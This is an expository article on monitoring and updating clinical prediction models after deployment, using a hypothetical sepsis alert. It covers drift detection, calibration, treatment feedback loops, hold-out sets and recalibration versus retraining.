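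Most hospitals don't need to limit the chance of a false alarm over a tool's whole lifetime. As a compromise, *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes limiting the chance of any false alarm within a moving period, using simulation to set the alarm limits. A hospital could then choose, for example, to tolerate a 10% chance of a false alarm in any twelve months.

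Farran compared eight detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. The table shows five of the detectors and gives each delay as an average number of observations.

| Detector | False alarm before a change | Sudden change detected | Delay, sudden change | Delay, change that spreads from one region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 | 115 |
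| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 | 1,919 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0% | 60 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8% | 405 | 2,050 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1 | 70 |

ADWIN had the fewest false alarms and the highest detection rate, and it was the fastest of the detectors that caught more than 90% of changes. But its false-alarm guarantee covers only a single window, so the risk of a false alarm grows the longer it runs, and 2,500 observations may be too few to show this. Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM, gave a false alarm in 99.6% of streams, and its short delays come only from the other 0.4%. Part of the reason is that Farran ran every competing detector at its default settings. The streams were also synthetic, and the model predicted a continuous quantity. A yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis carries less information per patient, so a hospital should expect longer delays.

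### Detecting a loss of calibration

A detector that monitors error rates can miss a model that has become overconfident but still classifies as many patients correctly. PITMonitor avoids this by recording where each outcome falls within the range the model predicted and raising an alarm if the pattern changes. It also raises an alarm if calibration improves, so staff have to check which way the pattern moved.

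For risk scores there is a more direct method. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, a team from the University of California, San Francisco and the FDA, adapted the CUSUM to calibration. In its simplest form, their statistic is

C(t) = max over s of ‖Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ‖, summed over patients s to t

where y is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 otherwise, p is the expected risk, and z is a short list of features, such as a constant and the predicted risk itself. The constant picks up risks that are too low or too high overall. The second feature picks up errors that cancel in the O:E ratio.

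The method sets its limits by simulating many histories in which the model is still calibrated and choosing limits that only a fixed share of those histories would ever cross. The limits adapt as the patient mix changes. In simulations with a 10% target, the false-alarm rate was too high with little baseline data and approached the target as the baseline grew. On past surgical records, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a fixed model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery.

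Davis and other researchers built a different calibration detector in 2020. It adjusts a calibration curve slightly after each patient, measures the gap between the predicted risk and the curve, and uses an adaptive window to check whether that gap is growing. It detected calibration drift accurately in simulations and case studies. After an alarm, it also identifies a stretch of recent data for updating the model, and in the simulations most of that data came from after the drift began. This is useful because retraining on a mixture of patients from before and after the drift began would correct only part of the error.

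The group later tried this kind of monitoring on a model of kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, it led to one retraining and two recalibrations in six years and gave better calibration than the original model, which overpredicted risk. The result is encouraging for acting on alarms, but it doesn't show that this detector beats a CUSUM. The numerical comparisons above come from simulated streams, and the clinical studies each tried only one method.

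### The case for guaranteed error rates

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), Dolin, Li and colleagues argue that hospitals should base monitoring on formal hypothesis tests. Their argument has five premises.

1. Clinical AI tools lose accuracy after release, and by the time clinicians notice, patients may already have come to harm.
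2. Current monitoring is mostly manual and sporadic, and it relies on averages that can hide a decline in one group of patients.
3. To act on a change, a hospital needs to know the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a real decline. Regulators also expect statistically valid monitoring.
4. Hypothesis tests supply those risks, and monitoring questions can take the form of a comparison between data from before and after release.
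5. The alternatives each lack something. Models that keep learning need a constant supply of labels and leave no fixed version to audit. Bayesian methods depend on prior probabilities that hospitals rarely have. Conformal methods assume that patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

For performance, the test they propose is

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

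where M₀ and M₁ are performance before and after release and τ is the largest acceptable drop. A second version asks only whether M₁ has fallen below a fixed minimum.

The first two premises are reasonable, although the best-known figure supporting the second is weaker evidence than it seems. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered tools had a surveillance plan, but the review studied gaps in reporting, so some makers may have plans they didn't publish. The third premise is hard to dispute.

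The fourth part of the argument is the weakest. Most of the tests the paper lists, such as the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, guarantee their error rate only when run once on a sample of fixed size. Monitoring involves repeated testing, which breaks that guarantee unless the hospital uses something like e-value procedures, which the paper mentions for hospitals that run many monitors at once.

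Under their rule, the hospital also accepts H₀ whenever the test finds no significant drop. In the sepsis example, a monthly test misses the fall to 60% more often than it finds it, so a year of reassuring results could be very weak evidence that the tool still works. A hospital that wants stronger evidence should reverse the hypotheses and test whether the data rule out a sensitivity of 60% or below. If the true figure is still 70%, that takes about 142 cases.

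The fifth premise involves a double standard. Dolin and colleagues reject conformal methods because patients' data are correlated over time, within sites and through treatment. But their own tests assume that patients within each period are independent draws from one distribution, which the same correlations also violate. For example, if septic patients come in groups of ten under the same clinical team, with a correlation of 0.05 within each group, the hospital needs 45% more cases, about 197 instead of 136. Results also shift with the seasons, even when the tool has no fault. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest modelling such known patterns and monitoring the variation that remains.

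In large samples, by contrast, even a very small decline can be statistically significant. In a health system with 50,000 sepsis cases, a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 69.5% would be significant, yet a hospital with 50 cases a month would miss only one more patient every four months. Davis and colleagues warned that clinicians may doubt the value of pausing or updating a model over such a small difference. The margin τ addresses that objection, but Dolin and colleagues leave the choice of its value to whoever runs the monitoring.

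Small hospitals cannot meet the usual standards at all, and for them I would be wary of copying a 5% test from a textbook.

Accepting a 20% risk of a false alarm cuts the number of cases needed from 136 to 64, or from 27 months to 13 at five cases a month. Looking only for a large decline reduces the number more. Detecting a fall from 70% to 40% takes roughly 15 cases, or three months. Davis and colleagues advised hospitals to check whether they have enough cases before they start, using published sample-size formulas for validating models.

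### Warning and stop thresholds

Crossing a warning threshold starts an investigation while the tool keeps running, whereas crossing a stop threshold means the tool is switched off until someone has found the cause. Yousef and colleagues recommend setting escalation thresholds in advance. Doing so makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

A false warning takes some staff time, while a false stop loses the invented hospital 35 correct alerts a month, so it makes sense to require less evidence for a warning than for a stop. A CUSUM limit of 3.5 would be a reasonable warning threshold for the sepsis alert. Compared with a limit of 6, it prevents missed alerts for about 11 patients each time sensitivity really falls to 60%, but it leads to one needless investigation roughly every three years. An obvious technical fault, such as a feed that sends every laboratory value as zero, justifies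 stopping the alert at once without any statistics.

Deciding how large a decline should count is harder. A tool with a net benefit below zero does more harm than having no alerts and treating nobody, but zero is probably too low a threshold for stopping its use. With 65 false alerts a month and a decision threshold of 10%, the sepsis alert's net benefit stays above zero until its sensitivity falls to 14%, and few clinicians would keep a tool that missed six cases in seven.

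This comparison is flawed because doctors would still find many of these patients without the tool. If they flagged 25 of the 50 on their own, with 40 false alarms, their net benefit would be 25/1,000 − 40/1,000 × 1/9, or about 0.021, and the tool would need a sensitivity above 56% to do better than they do. That is a far more sensible stop threshold, but it depends on how well doctors do without the alert, and a hospital that has used the tool for years may not know this.

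Davis and colleagues noted that calibration errors matter most near the decision threshold. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of about 10%, just high enough for an alert, but their true risk is 5%. Alerting on them finds 5 cases and raises 95 false alarms. At a 10% threshold, nine false alarms offset the benefit of finding one case, so these alerts do more harm than good. If another 100 patients have a predicted risk of 60% and a true risk of 45%, the error is three times as large, but all of them should still get an alert.

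A hospital could define an important decline as a true risk of 5% or less among patients with predictions between, say, 8% and 12%. If 100 patients a month fall in that band, the hospital would need data from about 183 of them, or nearly two months, to detect a drop in true risk from 10% to 5%. This definition would miss a fault that gave very sick patients very low scores, so the hospital would still need to monitor sensitivity.

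There is no agreed method for setting these thresholds. The acceptable error varies with the use of the tool, and clinicians disagree about how many false alarms to accept for each true one. Researchers often choose a threshold on technical grounds. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models that checked their calibration on the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones, and updated themselves if the error passed a threshold. The researchers tuned that threshold rather than deriving it from the harm a wrong prediction would do. Even a threshold based on harm may be unusable at a small hospital, where a decline that everyone agrees is serious can take two years to confirm.

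## When a tool changes the outcomes used to judge it

When a sepsis alert prompts treatment that prevents the sepsis, the hospital's records show the alert as a false alarm. This is a feedback loop, because the tool changes care, which changes the outcomes the hospital uses to judge or retrain the tool.

Suppose the hypothetical alert correctly flags 35 patients each month, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 14 of them. The table compares the resulting record with an ordinary month and with the earlier example in which sepsis became half as common.

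| | Ordinary month | Treatment prevents 14 cases | Sepsis half as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis cases | 50 | 36 | 25 |
| Alerts | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Correct alerts | 35 | 21 | 17.5 |
| PPV | 35% | 21% | 21% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

PPV can fall because an alert is working or because prevalence has fallen, and a chart of PPV alone can't be used to distinguish the two. Checking the number of alerts and the sensitivity as well can rule out a fall in prevalence, but not concept drift. For example, a narrower definition of sepsis that excluded 14 of the flagged patients would produce exactly the figures in the middle column.

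The alert's measured sensitivity falls as treatment prevents more cases. If treatment prevented 17 cases, measured sensitivity would be 18/33, or 55%. A hospital using the 56% stop threshold from the earlier example would switch off an alert that was preventing 17 cases of sepsis a month.

Successful treatment also distorts calibration. Cases among flagged patients fall to 60% of their previous number while cases among other patients stay the same, so the model's high predictions now look too high and the calibration slope falls. Successful alerts could have contributed to the falling slopes that Kopanitsa linked to missing data. Feedback cannot explain the overprediction in the VA's kidney injury models, because no clinician was using them.

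### Why retraining can make things worse

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in 2019, in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless*. Once a model guides treatment, the treatment changes outcomes, and the associations the model learned from older records no longer hold. They recommended modelling treatments together with the outcome.

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that adding treatments to an ordinary model is not enough. A clinician deciding whether to treat someone needs the treatment-naive risk, which is the risk without treatment. A model trained on treated patients estimates the risk that remains after whatever treatment similar patients received. It will therefore class some high-risk patients as low-risk, and retraining a successful model increases this error.

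A hypothetical group of patients has a 15% risk of sepsis if untreated and a 6% risk if treated early. The original model predicts 15%, which is above the 10% alert threshold, so staff are alerted and treat these patients early, and 6% of them develop sepsis. A model retrained on those records predicts 6%, so the alerts stop and the sepsis rate returns to 15%. The next retraining restores the alerts. Under every second version of the model, 9 more of every 100 such patients develop sepsis than under the versions in between.

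Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out when this happens. If ρₙ is the risk that version n of a model predicts for a patient, and h gives the risk that remains after doctors have acted on a prediction, then retraining on the latest data produces

ρₙ₊₁ = h(ρₙ)

Higher predictions prompt more treatment, which lowers the remaining risk, so h slopes downwards. Successive predictions therefore fall alternately above and below the point where the prediction equals the remaining risk. They settle at that point if h is shallow enough throughout, but end up alternating between two values if the slope there is −1 or below.

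Even when predictions settle, they can mislead doctors. Suppose the untreated risk is 30%, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough treatment to lower the actual risk by half a point, so that h(ρ) = 0.30 − 0.5ρ. Successive versions predict 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and eventually settle at 20%. That prediction is accurate, because it prompts just enough treatment to bring the risk down to 20%. But a doctor who reads it as the patient's risk without treatment will underestimate that risk by a third.

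Liley and colleagues give the example of a risk score that identifies a drug as a cause of emergency admissions. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need admission. A new score fitted to the original prescriptions and the later outcomes would underestimate the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues assumed a perfectly fitted model and no drift, so better data or software would not remove the problem. They also constructed a case in which a better method of fitting the model gave worse measured performance, which could lead a hospital to reject an improved model.

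### How much damage retraining does in simulation

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated feedback using records from 130,000 patients at Mount Sinai in New York and in a public intensive care database. In their first scenario, they divided the database into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. They simulated its use in the next period by changing a share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, then retrained the model and repeated the process. After each update, they set the threshold to give 90% sensitivity.

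When using the model prevented only 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted, a single retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 44% to 27%. That drop in specificity would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the journal version reports that models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining. These are relative losses, since the fall from 44% to 27% is a loss of 39%.

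Such a large loss from so few changed outcomes is surprising, and two features of the design may have added to it. Vaid and colleagues also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated low-risk, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of that rating. If a tenth of patients die, this adds about 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, while treatment removes 4.5. Neglect may therefore account for much of the loss, although Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining does harm even with little or no neglect. They also tested each model against the altered outcomes, so some of the apparent loss may come from the test labels rather than the model.

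Using one tool can also worsen another's performance. In the second scenario, a hospital used a model to predict kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. If using the first model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those 404 patients would have survived. The new model's specificity would then have fallen from 63% to 54%, but its AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.83.

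The third scenario had both models running at once. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other model's prediction out of date. The problem affected under 1% of predictions when staff acted on 10% of the correct ones. When they acted on 75%, it affected a quarter of the kidney predictions and 30% of the death predictions. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment, which means paying to collect new data each time.

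### Predictions that make themselves come true

A forecast can also lead doctors to withhold treatment. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* describes a model that predicts death for a patient who could have lived. The doctor trusts the prediction and gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction then appears correct in the record, and retraining on such cases makes the model predict death for more patients who could have lived.

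van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that AUROC can rise while this happens. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good forecast. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

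Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it gives everyone radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow group, but without it only 20 of the fast group survive. Withholding it from the fast group under the new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months. It also widens the survival gap between the groups, which raises the model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71.

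A change in AUROC can be a good or bad sign, depending on which patients the tool directs treatment to and whom the hospital treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved the following results for a simple case with two groups of patients, in which the hospital had previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Who now gets treatment | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
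| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. A sepsis alert that leads to early treatment for patients who would otherwise have missed it is closest to the first row, so its AUROC should fall if it works. The match is inexact because hospitals usually treated some of these patients early before they had the alert, but the table still shows that a fall in AUROC doesn't always mean that a tool is faulty.

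Checking calibration would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 100 survivors and only 80 lived. But a beneficial tool also loses calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved, for the same simple case, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after release has not changed patients' outcomes, and so has been useless for decisions. A steady calibration plot may therefore mean that clinicians are ignoring the tool. This result does not apply to a model that predicts the risk under each treatment.

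### Correcting for treatment

The easiest check is to look at patients who got no alert. Treating flagged patients early has little effect on the outcomes of unflagged patients, so if the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio falls among unflagged patients too, successful treatment is probably not the whole explanation. This check misses changes that affect only high-risk patients, and it is unreliable if alerts draw staff away from unflagged patients.

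Vaid and colleagues tried two simple corrections before retraining. One gave the model information on which patients' care had changed because of a prediction, and the other removed those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance. The first made models rely too heavily on the added information. The second makes the outcome rarer in the data, and a hospital with no record of which alerts staff followed might have to remove every flagged patient. In the invented hospital, that would leave 900 patients, including 15 cases, and the new model's training data would contain no typical high-risk patients.

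A better correction weights patients by how likely staff were to follow the alert. Suppose 40 of the 100 flagged patients look ill and 60 look well. Without early treatment, 25 of the first group and 10 of the second would develop sepsis. Staff ignore 8 alerts for patients who look ill and 30 for patients who look well, and 5 patients in each ignored group develop sepsis. The raw PPV among ignored alerts is 10/38, or 26%, which is too low because staff mostly ignored alerts for healthier patients. The weighted estimate is

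PPV = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/qᵢ

where N is the number of alerts, the sum covers the ignored ones, y is 1 if the patient developed sepsis and 0 otherwise, and q is the chance that staff ignore an alert for that kind of patient. Here q is 8/40 for patients who look ill and 30/60 for those who look well, so the estimate is (5/0.2 + 5/0.5)/100, or 35%, which is correct.

Much of this estimate depends on eight patients, and one more case among them would raise it by five percentage points. The method also fails if staff act on every alert for patients who look ill, because no untreated patients are left to represent them. This failure is more likely with a more accurate tool. If nurses respond to something the record omits, such as a patient's colour, the weights will be wrong and no one will be able to detect the error from the data.

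In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared ways of monitoring a simulated readmission model whose predictions influenced care. In the simulation, clinicians could book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. Booking more appointments for high-risk patients made the observed positive predictive value (the share of high-risk predictions that are correct) too low and the negative predictive value (the same share for low-risk predictions) too high. Feng and colleagues then increased the true readmission risk after the 500th patient and measured how quickly different CUSUM (cumulative sum) charts raised an alarm.

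An uncorrected chart was the fastest when risk rose for every patient, but only because the feedback had pushed PPV down before anything went wrong. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the corrected charts, the most powerful compared each patient's outcome with the predicted risk for the option that patient received, and looked for overconfident predictions in any group. It needs no weights and worked about equally well on ordinary and randomised data. Feng and colleagues judged the version for ordinary data a reasonable choice for their case. However, it requires a model that predicts a separate risk for each option, whereas the invented sepsis alert gives only one. It also still assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

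Randomising appointments sped up detection when the risk changed among patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the risk changed among those without one, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group.

Another remedy is to model treatment explicitly. If early treatment prevents 40% of sepsis, a hospital can divide the 21 recorded cases among flagged patients by 0.6 to recover the 35 that would have occurred without treatment. But if treatment at this hospital prevents only 20%, the 21 cases represent about 26 without treatment. The alert's PPV has then fallen to 26%, while the calculation still gives 35%. A hospital that overestimates how well its treatment works can therefore mistake a real decline in PPV for an effect of treatment.

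*Making predictions under interventions*, a case study of cardiovascular risk in New Zealand primary care, estimates the effect of treatment from patients' records and combines this estimate with their risk without treatment. It uses the same kind of weighting as above, so it needs similar assumptions. *Prediction Under Interventions* uses weighting for validation. To build test data in which every patient follows a given treatment plan, it drops patients once they depart from the plan and gives more weight to similar patients who remain. In simulations, this method correctly identified poor predictions, but its results were biased when the assumptions failed.

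Liley and colleagues also considered keeping the old model and adding the new one to it. Doctors would act on the old score first, and the new score would then estimate the remaining risk. This avoids the alternation in the sepsis example, but the hospital has to keep every earlier version running, and the resulting treatment could become very expensive.

Sometimes a hospital can choose an outcome that treatment does not change. Vaid and colleagues note that treatment cannot alter a diagnosis that was already true when the data were collected. For example, surgery after a scan doesn't change whether the scan showed a bleed, so this feedback doesn't affect the label for a tool that detects bleeding. For a sepsis alert, reviewers could judge whether the patient already had a serious infection when the alert fired. That question is easier to answer fairly, but it doesn't test whether the alert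 predicts sepsis before it develops, as it is supposed to.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter their own outcomes, lists a method for detecting feedback directly. The method, CB-PDD, is designed to determine whether the model or something external caused a change in the data. Most of the evidence in this field still comes from mathematical proofs and simulations, and none of the studies above measured how strong feedback is for a tool in routine use.

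### Withholding alerts from a random few

The most reliable remedy is to withhold alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients. The model runs in shadow mode for this group, and clinicians give their usual care. Liley and colleagues call the group a hold-out set and compare the arrangement to a clinical trial. Because the group is chosen at random, the hospital doesn't have to model how clinicians respond to alerts. It gets an unbiased PPV and suitable data for retraining, and it can also measure whether alerts prevent sepsis.

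Some patients in the hold-out set will develop sepsis that an alert would have prevented. In the example, 35% of flagged patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents 40% of those cases, so every 100 withheld alerts lead to 14 preventable cases. Detecting a fall in PPV from 35% to 25% takes about 132 withheld alerts. Collecting them takes 13 months if the hospital withholds a tenth of its alerts, and under three months if it withholds half. Either way, if PPV hasn't fallen, about 18 patients develop sepsis unnecessarily. A smaller hold-out set therefore spreads the harm over a longer period without reducing it, and a real decline goes unnoticed for longer.

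Whether it is acceptable to withhold alerts from some patients depends mainly on how strong the evidence is that the alerts work. Lunde's search of trial registries found that few devices have any evidence about patient outcomes, and a hospital that does not know whether an alert helps cannot assume that withholding it does harm. Patients without an alert get the care that everyone had before the tool was introduced, and they avoid any harm from false alarms. To confirm that alerts cut sepsis among flagged patients from 35% to 21%, the hospital would need to withhold about 78 alerts, which would take eight months if it withheld one in ten. About 11 of those patients would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented. However, if the result led the hospital to keep a tool that it might have withdrawn based on PPV alone, the alerts would prevent 14 cases every month.

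The argument for withholding alerts is much weaker once the hospital has this result, because withholding them would then expose patients to a known risk for the sake of monitoring that benefits those patients little. Liley and colleagues ask for the ethics to be considered carefully but do not propose a limit. A reasonable policy would be to withhold alerts at random while the tool is new, fix the number in advance, and stop early if the benefit becomes clear.

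After that, the hospital could restrict withholding to patients whose predicted risk is just above 10%. Its choice of 10% as the threshold implies that the expected benefit of an alert barely exceeds its expected harm at that risk. The hospital could also compare patients just above 10% with those just below, who get no alert anyway, so this would not require withholding any more alerts. If recorded sepsis drops abruptly where the alerts begin, the alerts are probably preventing it. Neither approach would reveal a fault confined to the sickest patients. For them, the hospital would have to rely on weighting or clinical review, because withholding a proven alert from someone with a 60% risk of sepsis would be very hard to justify.

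## When and how to update a model

Once a hospital has confirmed that a tool's accuracy has fallen, and that successful treatment does not explain the fall, it has six possible responses. The table lists them from the smallest change to the largest.

| Response | What changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Nothing in the model | An input arrives wrong, late or not at all |
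| Move the alert threshold | Which patients get an alert | The risks are off, but staff act only on the alert |
| Recalibrate | One or two numbers applied to every prediction | Risks are too high, too low or too extreme, but the ranking is sound |
| Revise some coefficients | The weights of a few inputs | One or two inputs have changed their meaning |
| Retrain | Every weight | Many associations have changed and recent cases are plentiful |
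| Replace | The inputs, the design or the product | The old inputs no longer predict the outcome |

Repairing data errors comes first because every later step uses the data. If a feed reports a laboratory result in the wrong unit and the hospital recalibrates the model to compensate, the predicted risks will become wrong again, in the other direction, when somebody fixes the feed.

Moving the alert threshold is the next easiest step. When sepsis became half as common in the earlier example, every patient's odds shrank by a factor of 0.49, so an alert set at a predicted risk of 10% went out at a true risk of about 5%. Raising the threshold to a predicted risk of 19% would bring the true risk at which alerts go out back to about 10%. A hospital may be able to do this even if its licence forbids changes to the model. But clinicians who read the predicted risk itself will still see a number nearly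 double the true risk.

Revising a few coefficients is appropriate when staff can identify which part of the model is at fault. Suppose doctors used to order a lactate test only for patients who looked ill, and the model learned that the order itself was a bad sign. If the hospital starts testing everyone, it can re-estimate that one coefficient and keep the rest.

These steps don't fully apply to an AI note writer, which has no predicted risk to recalibrate. Staff can change its instructions, change the documents it looks up, fine-tune the language model on new examples or switch to another model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 such techniques and cites a warning that some of them substantially alter behaviour while using almost no computing power. Editing one line of instructions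 could affect every note, so small changes aren't necessarily safe. The evidence in the rest of this section comes from models that predict risks.

### How recalibration works

The usual formula, which *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* traces to the statistician David Cox in 1958, is

logit(p') = a + b·logit(p)

where p is the old risk, p' is the new one and logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The intercept a moves all the risks up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. To estimate both, the hospital fits a logistic regression to recent patients with the old log-odds as the only input. To change the intercept alone, it fixes b at 1.

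In the example where sepsis became half as common, a is ln(0.49), or −0.72, and b is 1. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Subtracting 0.72 gives −2.11, which is a risk of about 11%.

The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme, like those of the deterioration and sepsis tools that Kopanitsa followed, whose calibration slopes fell to about 0.7. With a slope (b) of 0.7 and an intercept (a) of −0.88, a predicted risk of 60% falls to 35%, 1% rises to 1.6%, and 5% stays the same.

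Estimating even one number takes a fair amount of data. After one month with 25 sepsis cases, the 95% margin of error on a is about ±0.42, so the patient whose old risk was 20% could get a corrected risk anywhere from 7% to 16%. At a hospital a tenth the size, the range is 3% to 32%.

*A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that recalibration with a positive slope cannot change AUROC because it keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk. It also applies the same correction to everyone, so it can't fix a model that overestimates risk in one group of patients and underestimates it in another. More flexible curves can fit such errors better, but they can also fit noise, and some reorder patients, which amounts to building a different model.

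### How to choose the size of the update

Retraining discards what the old model had learned from a larger sample. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) proposes a four-step way to decide how much change the new data can support.

1. Choose a significance level, such as 5%.
2. Fit every coefficient again on the new patients and compare this retrained model with the original. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original and stop.
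3. Compare the retrained model with a version that has only a new intercept. If it does not fit significantly better, adopt the new intercept and stop.
4. Compare the retrained model with a version that has a new intercept and slope. If it does not fit significantly better, adopt the recalibrated version. Otherwise, adopt the retrained model.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed outcomes are under one model than under the other, and adjusts for the number of extra coefficients. Testing each candidate separately against the original would raise the risk of a needless update, because each test could produce a false positive by chance. In simulations, the fixed sequence kept this risk between 5% and 8%, and the risk was highest with only five cases per coefficient.

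Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on three existing models.

| Model | New patients | Fault in the original | Update selected | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing prostate cancer | 278 | Risks far too low | New intercept | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Death after brain injury | 822 | Risks not extreme enough | Retraining | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Serious infection in feverish children | 2,019 | Risks slightly too high | Retraining | 0.76, 0.77 |

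The prostate model was developed on clinic patients, 20% of whom had slow-growing cancer. Among the new patients, whose cancers were found through screening, the figure was 49%. The new intercept added 2.58 to the log-odds, enough to raise a predicted 10% to 59%. Retraining fit the new patients' data far better than the original model did, with a test statistic of 326 on 8 degrees of freedom. Its improvement over changing the intercept alone was about what chance would produce, with a statistic of 7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom. Retraining would also have done harm by making predictions too extreme. Its calibration slope, ideally 1, was 0.86 after correction for overfitting, and 0.76 when the researchers used only the first 100 men.

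In the other two cases, the procedure selected retraining, but AUROC rose by only 0.01. A significant result is evidence that the coefficients have changed, but it doesn't show whether patients will benefit from new ones.

The likelihood ratio test suits regression models, whereas many clinical tools are random forests or neural networks. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, built a test that works for both. In simulations, the choice it favoured depended on the type of drift:

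- With no drift, it favoured no update.
- With a different patient mix, it favoured no update or a modest recalibration.
- With a different outcome rate, it favoured a new intercept.
- With changed links between inputs and outcome, it favoured retraining.

The updates the test selected gave calibration as good as or better than more complex ones. On Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital records, however, the test was too cautious when the update sample was small, and later performance suggested that a more extensive update might have been better.

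In *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020), the group then compared three policies: never updating the model, retraining it every year, and updating it according to the test's results. Following the test mostly meant recalibrating the model occasionally, and it produced better-calibrated predictions than either alternative. The four types of model in the study needed updates of different sizes at different times, which is a reason not to apply a single policy to all of a hospital's tools.

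Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested retraining under harsher conditions. They fitted a model to predict death within a year to data from 2,853 US lung transplant patients from 2007 to 2009, then simulated quarterly updates from 2010 to 2015, each based on about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The last column shows the results when each update also used the seven previous quarters.

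| Strategy | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope | Slope with older data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Retrain | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Retraining estimated 15 coefficients with about four deaths per coefficient, and the model's predicted risks became almost worthless. Closed testing did little better, although it retrained the model in only 5 of the 24 quarters. Each quarter's update started from the previous quarter's model, even if that model had been badly retrained.

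The comparison gives recalibration an advantage because the original model could barely rank patients, and there was little ranking ability to recover. Mortality after 2009 was 13.2%, and a model that gave every patient that risk would have had a Brier score of about 0.115, close to the best in the table. The simulation also used each patient's one-year outcome to update the model for the next quarter, whereas a real transplant programme would have to wait a year for those outcomes.

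### Four triggers for an update

**A fixed schedule** is the simplest trigger. The hospital or the maker updates the model every six months or every year, whatever the monitoring shows. Schedules are easy to staff, and they catch slow changes that alarms would miss. In the transplant study, more frequent recalibration worked slightly better, but retraining worked better when Schnellinger and colleagues waited longer and collected more data. The right interval depends on the type of update and the type of model, as well as the speed of drift. The Vanderbilt thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* concluded that regression models need more frequent attention than machine learning models.

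Updating a model on a fixed schedule works poorly when change is sudden. With yearly updates, an abrupt fault goes uncorrected for six months on average. The US score for allocating donor lungs was updated only twice in its first decade, in 2010 and 2015. When little changes, a fixed schedule also leads to unnecessary updates, each of which could introduce an error.

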